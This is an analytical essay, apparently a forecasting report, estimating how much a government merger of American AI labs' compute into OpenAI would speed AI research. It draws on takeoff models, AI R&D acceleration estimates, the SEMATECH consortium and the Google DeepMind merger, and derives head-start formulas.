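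Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on these exponents. In the first quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged 5.8 times as much code as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, Kwa's method gives 2.4 times as much research labour. Yet in April Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. For that much extra labour to less than double progress, labour's exponent would have to be below 0.79. If the two exponents add up to 1, compute's is above 0.21, and a merger that quadrupled compute would make research at least 1.3 times as fast.

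That lower bound may not hold, because AI systems may write longer code for the same function. Kwa's rough central estimate, from an early-2025 trial with open-source developers, is that the code is 1.8 times as long. With that correction, research labour rose only 1.8-fold, and Anthropic's statement no longer implies any limit on the exponents.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a series of OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and combines it with the company's own projections to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress. But the spending trend alone doesn't isolate compute's effect on progress either, because OpenAI's compute and staff grew together over those years.

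The poll question about ten times more compute is the most relevant to the minister's decision, because it is about what the same people could do with more chips. The top of the Twitter bracket implies a speedup of 1.5 from a fourfold increase in compute. Frontier researchers might gain more because their work needs more compute, and one informed guess, Greenblatt's, is 1.9. The working estimate of 1.7 lies between these two figures, so there is no strong reason to change it.

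However, the poll asked people about their own research, whereas a merger would give more chips to everyone at once, including colleagues working on the same ideas. OpenAI may already have better evidence, because when it moved chips away from Astra in August 2026, other projects suddenly got more compute, presumably with much the same staff. Comparing those projects' progress before and after the move would come close to measuring how much a merger's extra compute would speed up research.

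## Would a merger end duplicated work, or would it lose useful variety?

Rival labs already test some of the same ideas, usually without knowing it, and a merger could stop this. But when everyone in a project gets more chips, some colleagues will use them to duplicate each other's work, so a merger could increase duplication within the project. It could also leave fewer independent teams to try something different.

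Some of the rivals' findings already reach OpenAI, so the minister's project would gain less from their chips than the takeoff models imply. A research speed of about 1.4 seems more realistic than 1.7, and poor management or the loss of the best researchers could cancel most of the gain.

### Work that rival labs repeat

Labs repeat each other's discoveries because they keep many of them secret. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a Redwood Research post, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe the best balance between model size and the amount of training data, and working them out takes many training runs. Several labs may therefore have done much the same research.

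Rival labs also tend to improve at about the same time. In November 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0, but GPT-5.2, released 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.7. Three weeks is too short to copy a new method and train a large model with it, so OpenAI had presumably already been working on comparable improvements.

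Stanford HAI (2026) found that, as of March 2026, 22 points separated first-placed Anthropic from fourth-placed OpenAI on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models. With that gap, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

Similar scores among the labs' models suggest that no lab has many secrets that would transform the others' work. The labs may still have run different experiments, since different methods can produce equally good models.

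### How quickly methods spread

The lab that finds a new method may keep it secret for a while, and its rivals then need time to work out the details and train a model.

| Case | Delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | From the end of OpenAI's main training run to release | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | From the earliest known work to release | At least 10 months |
| o1 | From release to several rivals' reasoning models | Some months |
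| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model | From release to a near-reproduction by academics | 7 months |
| Leading closed models in 2026 | Until open models reach similar scores | 4 months on average |
| Leading US models since 2023 | Until Chinese models reach similar scores | 7 months on average |

The first two delays come from Buck and the others from Epoch AI. Copying can be much faster than the delays in the table. Epoch AI cites hearsay that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement. Copying can also be incomplete. The academics' version of AlphaFold 2 scored 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for the original. Even a lab that understands a new method immediately may need about three months for a new training run.

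Researchers also carry ideas between labs. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier companies as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", since they hire from the same small group and buy each other's services. Buck often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

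Buck estimates that, for a well-connected safety researcher, access to one company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Much of the value comes from knowing how companies handle safety, and Buck considers secrets about algorithms the least important part.

If the rivals' secrets were worth as much to OpenAI, pooling them would advance its software by at most two and a half months. This gain would come only once, because OpenAI would have learned the same things a little later anyway. If software accounts for half of AI progress, pooling secrets would advance OpenAI's AI capabilities by little more than a month.

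Proprietary methods seem to matter more for making small models efficient than for improving the best ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest test score fell by a factor of 50. Shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally to such gains, but proprietary methods did less to improve the most capable models. Pooling these methods might therefore give a merged project more efficient AI research assistants, but improve its largest model less.

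A few secrets are worth far more than the average. A merger in late 2023 would have given every member lab OpenAI's work on reasoning models about ten months before o1 came out. Secrets may also become more valuable. Buck expects competition to keep labs releasing models quickly for now, but a company whose AI systems gave it a solid lead could more easily keep its best models and methods to itself.

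### What the other labs' chips would add

A merger is less valuable if OpenAI would learn about other labs' findings anyway. Duplicated work makes it more valuable, because the merged project can find a better use for chips that other labs use only to repeat OpenAI's experiments.

Suppose there are four equal labs. Let q be the share of each rival's experiments that repeat OpenAI's own, and s the share of the benefit from the rest that reaches OpenAI anyway. Counting OpenAI's own experiments as 1, the merger multiplies the useful experiments behind its progress by:

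**4 / (1 + 3 × (1 − q) × s)**

The table puts this multiple into the AI Futures Model, with the same weight of 0.63 on compute as before.

| Share of other findings that reaches OpenAI | Research speed if rivals repeat none of OpenAI's work | If they repeat half | If they repeat all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| One half | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Three quarters | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

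Nobody has measured either share. Big ideas spread well between labs, and if OpenAI hears of one three months late, the delay hardly matters for a capability two years away. But labs have little reason to share failed experiments or small adjustments, which probably make up most of their work. MiniMax and Z.ai could in principle copy the leaders, yet they still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. The middle value in the table, 1.4, is a reasonable guess.

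### Overlap and variety inside one project

Teams within a larger project can also duplicate work. Two teams may test the same idea because neither has read the other's results, or because managers have told both to work on the most promising problem. The exponent of 0.65 on experiment compute already accounts for some of this duplication, so subtracting that part separately would count it twice. AIs doing research could duplicate more work than human researchers do, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas.

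Some repetition is useful because two labs that find the same improvement independently can both be more confident that it works. Separate labs also try different approaches. Suppose four labs each have a 30% chance of choosing the approach that leads to the next breakthrough. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A merged project that tries only one approach has a 30% chance, but it can get back to 76% by giving four teams enough chips and letting each choose its own approach independently.

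It is less clear whether its managers would allow this. Epoch AI suggests that labs with large training runs tend to stick to proven methods because they have more to lose if a risk fails, while labs with few chips have to try unusual ways of saving compute. A merged project with the largest run ever attempted would have even more reason to be cautious, though it could still take risks in small experiments, where it would lose little if they failed.

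### Forethought's analysis of a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers the same trade-off for a whole country. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Hadshar and Davidson expect pooled compute to speed up American development, but a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. They don't estimate how large these effects are, and they conclude that the net result is unclear.

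China could also respond by merging its own AI projects, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. This could cancel any gain in the American lead, which Epoch AI has measured at between 4 and 14 months since 2023, but it wouldn't slow the minister's project. A blockade of Taiwan, another response that Hadshar and Davidson consider, would slow the project directly by cutting off new chips.

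They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They could hold this view even if a merger made research much faster.

The commenter Xavier_ORourke objected that the note took the speedup from pooled compute too much for granted. They argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run first and how to fix failed training runs, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. They expected full consolidation to slow AI down because private companies already had strong incentives and plenty of capital.

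Hadshar replied that the note did mention bureaucracy and reduced innovation, and tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress than speed it up. She added that she hadn't thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have, and might change her mind if it were a lot more.

At a research speed of 1.4 times OpenAI's, the minister's project would lose its whole advantage if poor management made it 29% less productive than OpenAI. At 1.7 times, it could be about 40% less productive and still keep up. Losses of this size seem possible in a large new government organisation, but not inevitable.

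The commenter's best argument is that the leader among several competing labs is likely to be one of the better-run ones, whereas a single new project could be run well or badly. If management quality follows a bell curve across labs, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical lab. A new project with typical management would give up that advantage.

How much this matters depends on the kind of merger. Hadshar and Davidson count closing every project except the leading one as centralisation, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain takes over its rivals' chips. A minister who gave OpenAI its rivals' chips would keep the management that had already done well. But with no American competitor left, it would be harder to notice if that management got worse.

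### SEMATECH and other research consortia

SEMATECH is one of the best-studied cases of rivals pooling research. Fourteen American chip companies founded the consortium in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology, and the US government paid about half of its $200 million yearly budget. Members sent about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership reduced spending by about 1.4% of sales. For the members in their data, this came to $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research budget. They interpreted the drop as a sign that members no longer had to pay separately for the same work. Their productivity estimates were too noisy to show any effect.

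The figures imply only moderate duplication. The data included six members, and each paid SEMATECH at most $15 million a year. If their total spending, including these fees, fell by $300 million, they cut their own research by at most $390 million, or about $2 for every dollar SEMATECH spent. If all six would otherwise have done everything SEMATECH did, each dollar it spent would have replaced $6 of their own spending.

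A similar saving would not speed up AI research much. If a merged project freed 9% of its experiment compute by ending duplication, it would have 10% more for new experiments. In the AI Futures Model, this would make research about 4% faster.

Even the $300 million is doubtful. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found reporting errors in Irwin and Klenow's paper and could not reproduce many of its results. After adding more companies and extending the data to 1998, they still got large margins of error, and concluded only that SEMATECH seemed to reduce members' research spending somewhat. They also pointed out that shared research can make a company's own projects more worthwhile, so spending could rise even when duplication falls.

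The members evidently found SEMATECH useful, because they kept paying for it after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. But the consortium started slowly in 1988 and 1989 and changed direction several times in its first years. Three companies had left by early 1993, complaining that it had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers.

Evidence from Japan is more favourable. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found that companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used patents to measure results before, during and after each consortium. Consortia did best when they worked on basic research and when members had much to learn from each other. They did slightly worse when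 members competed in the same product markets.

AI labs have much to learn from each other, but they compete directly and much of their research is close to a product. A full merger would remove the competition between members, so direct competition may not be a drawback. But it would also remove the separate laboratories that consortium members kept, and most of the variety with them. These studies are therefore better evidence about sharing knowledge than about combining whole organisations. They also suggest that a government could end some duplication through a consortium, without moving any chips.

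### Mergers of AI groups

Google's merger of its Brain team with DeepMind is a closer precedent. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and promised greater speed and simpler decisions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as Fortune (2023) reported. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management.

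The reorganisation lasted at least a year. In April 2024 Google moved more of the teams that build AI models from its research division into Google DeepMind, according to Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams* (2024). Pichai said the first merger had helped accelerate the Gemini models and had unified the company's machine-learning infrastructure, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*.

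Pichai had ordered the merger, so this is weak evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind did reach the top of Epoch AI's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, almost two years after the merger. But Google also bought many chips and hired people in that time, and nobody knows how the teams would have done if they had stayed separate.

The minister's merger would probably be harder than Google's. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so both groups already worked for the same company. Google didn't have to combine rival businesses or move staff to a secure government site.

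Meta's experience suggests that a new organisation can become competitive in less than a year. Meta assembled its Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 and released Muse Spark in April 2026. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about one point below GPT-5.4, OpenAI's main model at the time. That gap is less than a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. However, Meta already had its chips and was hiring researchers who wanted to come, and several prominent recruits soon left.

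### The practical costs of merging

The labs' chips would not all be useful immediately, because engineers would have to rework code for different types of chip and learn each site's tools. The project could avoid much of this work by leaving each data centre's software in place and sending each centre whole experiments that it can already run. Distance between sites matters little for such experiments, though it could limit large training runs.

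Suppose the project can use only half of the other labs' chips in its first months. It then has 2.5 times OpenAI's compute instead of 4 times. In the AI Futures Model, this lowers research speed from 1.7 to 1.4, without accounting for findings that already reach OpenAI. Speed falls by a smaller proportion than compute because the last chips add the least.

Losing researchers could do more harm. Axios reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Many also want shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. A government project could offer plenty of compute, but probably less freedom and no shares. If every large American lab joined, researchers would have fewer rival labs to move to, but they could still join a start-up or stop working.

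The minister should worry most about losing the best people. Under the earlier assumptions about research taste, the best quarter of OpenAI's researchers get about 1.6 times the average value from each experiment. If they all left and nobody replaced them, average taste would fall by a fifth and coding labour by a quarter. The project's research speed would then fall from 1.7 to 1.3, if we again ignore findings from other labs. Researchers from the merged labs could fill some of these places if they stayed.

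Security rules could keep out others who want to stay. Aschenbrenner's version of the project moves researchers to a secure site, and background checks for secret work often take months. Some researchers might never pass them because of their nationality or family ties. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so a strict citizenship rule could exclude many experienced people. The project could let staff without clearance work on less sensitive experiments, but this would limit what colleagues could share and bring back some of the duplication that the merger should end.

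Reorganisation also takes time away from research. If the project falls d months behind where OpenAI would have been, and research then runs at a constant speed of r, it catches up after a further:

**d / (r − 1) months**

A merged project that works at half OpenAI's speed for its first six months falls three months behind. If it then works at 1.7 times OpenAI's speed, it catches up about ten months after the merger began. At 1.4 times, it catches up after 13.5 months, and at 1.2 times, after 21 months. These figures cover software only, so a larger training run could help the project catch up sooner, while a decline in its research speed would delay it.

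## Do AI systems that do research change the value of pooled compute?

In the past, extra chips let a lab run more experiments, but people had to write the code and watch the runs. AI agents now do much of that work, and they run on chips too. If four equally sized labs pool their compute, the merged project can run four times as many agents and experiments as one lab could, without hiring anyone.

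The extra agents make a merger somewhat more valuable. In the AI Futures Model, they raise the project's research speed from about 1.4 to about 1.6. Better AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This feedback can turn a small advantage into a large lead in capability, but it doesn't lengthen the project's head start.

### How much research AI does now

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) handed to them in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do.

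According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that required writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. A merged project would need a lot of similar low-level code to get the labs' different chips working together, so agents might help least with the merger itself.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest users have since reached $23,000, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Spending can rise much faster than useful work. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress was probably speeding up less than its measures of activity, and that people still set research priorities.

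At Anthropic, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that this equals about 2.8 times as much research labour. The result hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would have shifted time away from it, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to reach eight times the output. Kwa's central estimate is slightly lower, at 2.5, partly because people now write programs they would not have bothered to write before.

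METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on company data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's tentative estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

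### Coding 100 times as fast, research 5 times as fast

The superhuman coders in *AI 2027* are many fast copies of an AI as good as a lab's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that these copies, using only 5% of the lab's compute, would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about 5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

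They reached the lower figure by listing what a lab could do with almost unlimited coding.

| Effect of very fast coding | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| The lab can give most of its chips to one urgent project at a time | 1.5–3 |
| Teams find ways to use smaller experiments | 1.2–2 |
| Bugs and failed runs waste less compute | 1.2–2 |
| Each experiment tests more things | 1.1–1.5 |
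| All copies share the same blind spots | 0.8–1 |

Together these come to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5. All the numbers are guesses, but every gain comes from using chips better, so a lab with very fast coding would still have plenty of use for more chips.

AI systems that do research could make extra chips more useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a team with five times its usual compute to work about five times as fast if it had superhuman coders, and 1.5 times as fast if it didn't.

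They estimated that an AI as good as the best human researcher, and not just the best programmer, would speed up software progress by a factor of 25. That estimate included a guess directly relevant to a merger, that 30 times as many researchers, all already working at high speed, would only triple the pace. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, four times as many AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6, or between 1.2 and 2.1 using their 90% interval.

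### The dispute over Anthropic's fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated that AI, including its new model Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt worked out what would follow if everyone at the company did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

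If AI made staff work four times as fast, and research speed scaled with labour to the power of 0.55, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt doubted that the gain was fourfold, and guessed that AI helped as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast. By the same calculation, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

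Part of the disagreement is about what "productivity" means. Someone who would need four days to do today's work without AI may not be getting four times as much done, because without AI they would have skipped some of it. People also misjudge their own speed. In an early-2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) asked workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

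Anthropic also thought that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt thought this estimate was far too high. After METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working if progress had already doubled.

Cotra reasoned that software must be improving two to three times as fast, since training compute didn't speed up. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months labour might have to rise about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

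| Estimate | How much faster staff must work for AI progress to double |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 times |
| Cotra | 4–9 times at first, later about 10 |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

A higher number in this table is good news for the minister, because if even very fast staff barely speed up research, compute must be holding it back. If the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1 and a third of progress comes from larger training runs, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.75 on compute, and four times the chips would make research 2.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.45 gives a speedup of 1.9 times, and the range he considers plausible, 0.3 to 0.7, gives 1.5 to 2.6 times.

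Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the speedup came from AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more experiment compute. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out experiment compute. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's recent progress is partly evidence of what the extra compute from a merger could do.

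### What more agents would add to a merger

Under Greenblatt's formula, research goes four times as fast if employees work four times as fast and have four times the experiment compute. The minister's project would fall well short of a fourfold speedup because pooled chips mostly add more agents rather than make each agent faster.

By OpenAI's figures, its research organisation got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in August, or 4.1 workdays in total. As a rough estimate, if a merger quadrupled the agent effort and left the staff unchanged, the total would rise to 13.4 workdays, which is 3.3 times as much. The table shows the AI Futures Model's results with this increase, using the same weight of 0.63 on compute as before.

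| Assumption about rivals' research | Extra chips add only experiments | They also add agents |
|---|---|---|
| None of it reaches OpenAI or repeats its work | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Half repeats OpenAI's work, and OpenAI gets half the benefit of the rest | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Greenblatt's exponents give a larger increase, from 1.9 to 2.6 on the assumptions in the top row, if quadrupling labour by adding workers is equivalent to doubling the workers' speed. Both calculations probably overstate what agents contribute, since they treat a workday of agent effort as a full replacement for a workday of human effort. People still choose the priorities, and they have four times as much work to direct and check when the number of agents quadruples.

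A lab can also get more AI research agents without a merger. Dean expected a leading lab at the end of 2027 to use 6% of its chips for these agents and 35% for experiments. That lab could double its agents by cutting the share of chips for experiments to 29%. If it doesn't, it presumably expects the extra agents to be worth less than the experiments it would give up.

As AI labour becomes abundant, more of a merger's benefit comes from experiments. In the AI Futures Model, quadrupling experiment compute would make research 1.7 times as fast. The speedup would be 1.9 times if AI had already made coding labour ten times as productive, and 2.5 times if coding labour were unlimited.

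### Testing larger groups of agents

The most direct evidence would come from the test Trammell proposed, in which increasingly large groups of agents work on one problem for the same length of time. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the question had "barely been studied" and suggested using NanoGPT for the test, a small language model that researchers compete to train as quickly as possible.

Every group has to work for the same length of time because progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out, so a group that has worked longer will seem less productive for that reason alone. Researchers could compare groups of different sizes over the same period to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work or spend too much effort on coordination. They could then improve the agents' tools and see whether a larger group becomes useful.

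A version of the study for the minister would need four groups: one with ordinary resources, one with four times the agents, one with four times the experiment compute, and one with both. Comparing the last two would show how much the extra agents add once a project has the chips for its experiments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared models rather than numbers of agents on a fixed task. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but it suggests that switching to a better model can help about as much as the minister could hope for from four times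 the chips.

### What more copies can't supply

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell's example is that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that shared blind spots would reduce a team of AI programmers to between 80% and 100% of its potential, but a team of AI researchers to between about 30% and 95%.

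A merger could help here by bringing together models that different companies trained in different ways. Agents based on Claude, Gemini and GPT presumably share fewer blind spots than the same number of agents based on GPT alone. The merged project would lose this advantage if it retired the older models and ran everything on a single successor. Trammell expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

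More copies also don't give each agent better research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey found a 6.25-fold gap between a company of top employees and one of median employees, and choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 in that gap. They thought a very large number of AI researchers could improve a lab's choices by giving each experiment more thought. But adding this to their other expected gains gave a 417-fold research speedup, which they considered too high.

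A merged project can improve its agents' research taste by using some of the pooled chips to train a better model. That leaves fewer chips for experiments, and the benefit comes only after the training run ends.

### Feedback from better AI to faster research

A better model that does research can help produce a still better one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled this for a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, assuming that ideas keep getting harder to find. They distinguish a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

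In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinitely fast, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

A merger would strengthen the technological loop by giving AI researchers more chips. It could weaken the economic loop if the minister shut down the labs' products, because customers' payments now help buy new chips. The government would then have to replace that money.

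The effect of feedback on a merger can be seen by adding it to the Jones law:

**growth rate of S = r × g × S^(f − β)**

S is software efficiency, which starts at 1, and g is its current growth rate at the leading lab. r is research speed relative to the leading lab's, so r is 1 for that lab. The exponent f is the strength of the feedback, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The next table assumes that r is 1.5 for the merged project, the leading lab's software efficiency is now growing fivefold a year, and chips and staff stay fixed. The goal is software 25 times as efficient as today's.

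| Strength of feedback | Leading lab alone | Merged project | Head start | Project's software relative to the lab's after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the rising difficulty (f − β = −0.3) | 40 months | 27 months | 13 months | 1.7 times as efficient |
| Equal to it (f − β = 0) | 24 months | 16 months | 8 months | 2.2 times |
| Stronger (f − β = 0.3) | 15 months | 10 months | 5 months | 8.1 times |

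If AI systems that do research create strong feedback, a merged project that does research 1.5 times as fast as the leading lab gains an eightfold lead in software after a year. But the feedback also speeds up the leading lab, which would reach the goal much sooner on its own. The merged project always needs two thirds as much time as the lab, so the merger saves fewer months when both go faster.

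Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research input improves software by 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. That range includes both strong feedback and feedback too weak to keep growth from slowing.

If feedback is very strong, a merger may come too late to matter. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding speedup would lead to superintelligence within a year. Suppose OpenAI alone would reach superintelligence in twelve months. A merged project that worked at half OpenAI's speed for six months while it reorganised, and then at 1.5 times OpenAI's speed, would also take twelve months.

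## How much time would a merger save once the limits are counted?

Two years after the merger, the minister's project would in a middle case be about five months ahead of where OpenAI alone would have been. It would be about eleven months ahead in a favourable case and three months behind in an unfavourable one. No published takeoff model includes a merger, so these figures are only an illustration that combines parts of several models.

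### From research effort to a head start

With the extra AI agents counted, the project starts with m times OpenAI's research effort, where m is about 1.6, or 2.2 if OpenAI would otherwise have learned none of its rivals' findings. To convert m into months saved, we also need to know how fast OpenAI's research effort would have grown without a merger.

Research effort would probably have about doubled each year. If OpenAI's compute and AI agents triple each year and its staff doubles, effort grows 1.9-fold a year under the AI Futures Model's formula. METR's simpler model assumes compute grows 2.6-fold and human labour doubles each year until 2029. At the midpoints of its exponent ranges, effort grows 2.2-fold a year, before counting the work AI takes over.

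In the Jones law, the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on how good the software already is. Getting from today's software to a given better version therefore takes the same total effort, whether a project does the work quickly or slowly.

Suppose that without a merger, OpenAI would put in 1 unit of effort in the first year after the merger date. If effort doubles yearly, the second year adds 2 units and the third adds 4, so the running totals are 1, 3 and 7. A merged project with 1.6 times the effort has totals of 1.6, 4.8 and 11.2. OpenAI alone would take a little over two and a half years to reach 4.8 units. The merged project reaches that total in two years, so its software is about six months ahead.

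The general formula follows the same steps. If effort grows at a continuous rate g (0.69 when it doubles yearly), the total effort OpenAI spends in t years is proportional to e^(gt) − 1. The project spends m times as much. OpenAI alone matches this after T years, where:

**e^(gT) − 1 = m × (e^(gt) − 1)**

Solving for T and subtracting t gives the head start in software after t years:

**head start = ln(1 + m × (e^(gt) − 1)) / g − t**

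As t grows, the exponential term becomes so large that the 1s stop mattering. What remains is ln(m) + gt, divided by g, minus t. So the eventual head start is:

**ln(m) / g**

The table applies these formulas when effort doubles every year.

| Project's research effort relative to OpenAI's (m) | Head start after one year | After two years | After four years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.4 months | 3.0 months | 3.2 months |
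| 1.4 | 3.2 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 1.6 | 4.5 months | 6.4 months | 7.7 months | 8.1 months |
| 2.2 | 8.1 months | 11.1 months | 13.1 months | 13.7 months |

For software to be a full year ahead after two years, the project would need 2.3 times OpenAI's effort.

The formula no longer includes β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Harder ideas slow both projects at the same software level, so they don't change how many months separate the two. Feedback from better AI drops out for the same reason, as long as its strength depends only on the software level. But feedback does help both projects reach every goal sooner, which leaves the head start less time to build up.

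### If compute were the only input

A merger usually saves less time in takeoff models than under the scenario writers' rule, which divides the logarithm of the compute multiple by the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor. Diminishing returns alone don't explain the gap. Although four times the compute produces much less than four times the research, this would not change the eventual head start if compute were the only research input.

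Let k be the compute multiple and λ the exponent on compute, so that m = k^λ. If compute grows at a continuous rate c, research effort grows at λc. The eventual head start is then:

**ln(m) / g = (λ × ln k) / (λ × c) = ln(k) / c**

The exponent cancels because it reduces the benefits of the merger and of OpenAI's ordinary growth by the same proportion. This leaves the scenario writers' rule. If the merged pool is four times OpenAI's compute and compute triples each year, the eventual head start in software is 15 months, whatever the exponent.

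The exponent does affect how soon the gain arrives. After one year, the project's software is nine months ahead with an exponent of 0.65, but only six months ahead with 0.4.

The cancellation no longer holds once labour is included, because OpenAI's staff would have kept growing anyway and merging only the chips adds no staff. The eventual head start in software is then the rule's answer multiplied by compute's share of the growth in research effort. In METR's model, with the middle exponents and before counting automation, that share is 82%. Compute grows only 2.6-fold a year in that model, so the rule gives 17 months, and 82% of that is a head start of about 14 months.

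An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives labour two thirds of the weight in research and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute triples each year, it accounts for only 54% of the growth in research effort, which cuts the merger's head start from 15 months to about eight. The appendix considers a compute slowdown rather than a merger. It finds that halving compute growth would slow growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45%, instead of the 50% in the compute-only version. Including labour makes less difference there because task length also rises directly with training compute.

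### Adding the larger training run

The project also gains from training on more chips. We can't simply add this gain to the head start in software. A project that is 15 months ahead in training compute and six months ahead in software is not 21 months ahead in capability, because OpenAI would have advanced in both during those months. The head start in capability is a weighted average:

**capability head start = compute's share × head start in training compute + software's share × head start in software**

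If training compute triples and software efficiency grows fivefold each year, software accounts for about 60% of normal AI progress. *AI 2027* assumed half, and Greenblatt assumed two thirds. In most of the simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most progress towards human-level AI comes from software. If software's share is 60%, the project in the example is 9.6 months ahead.

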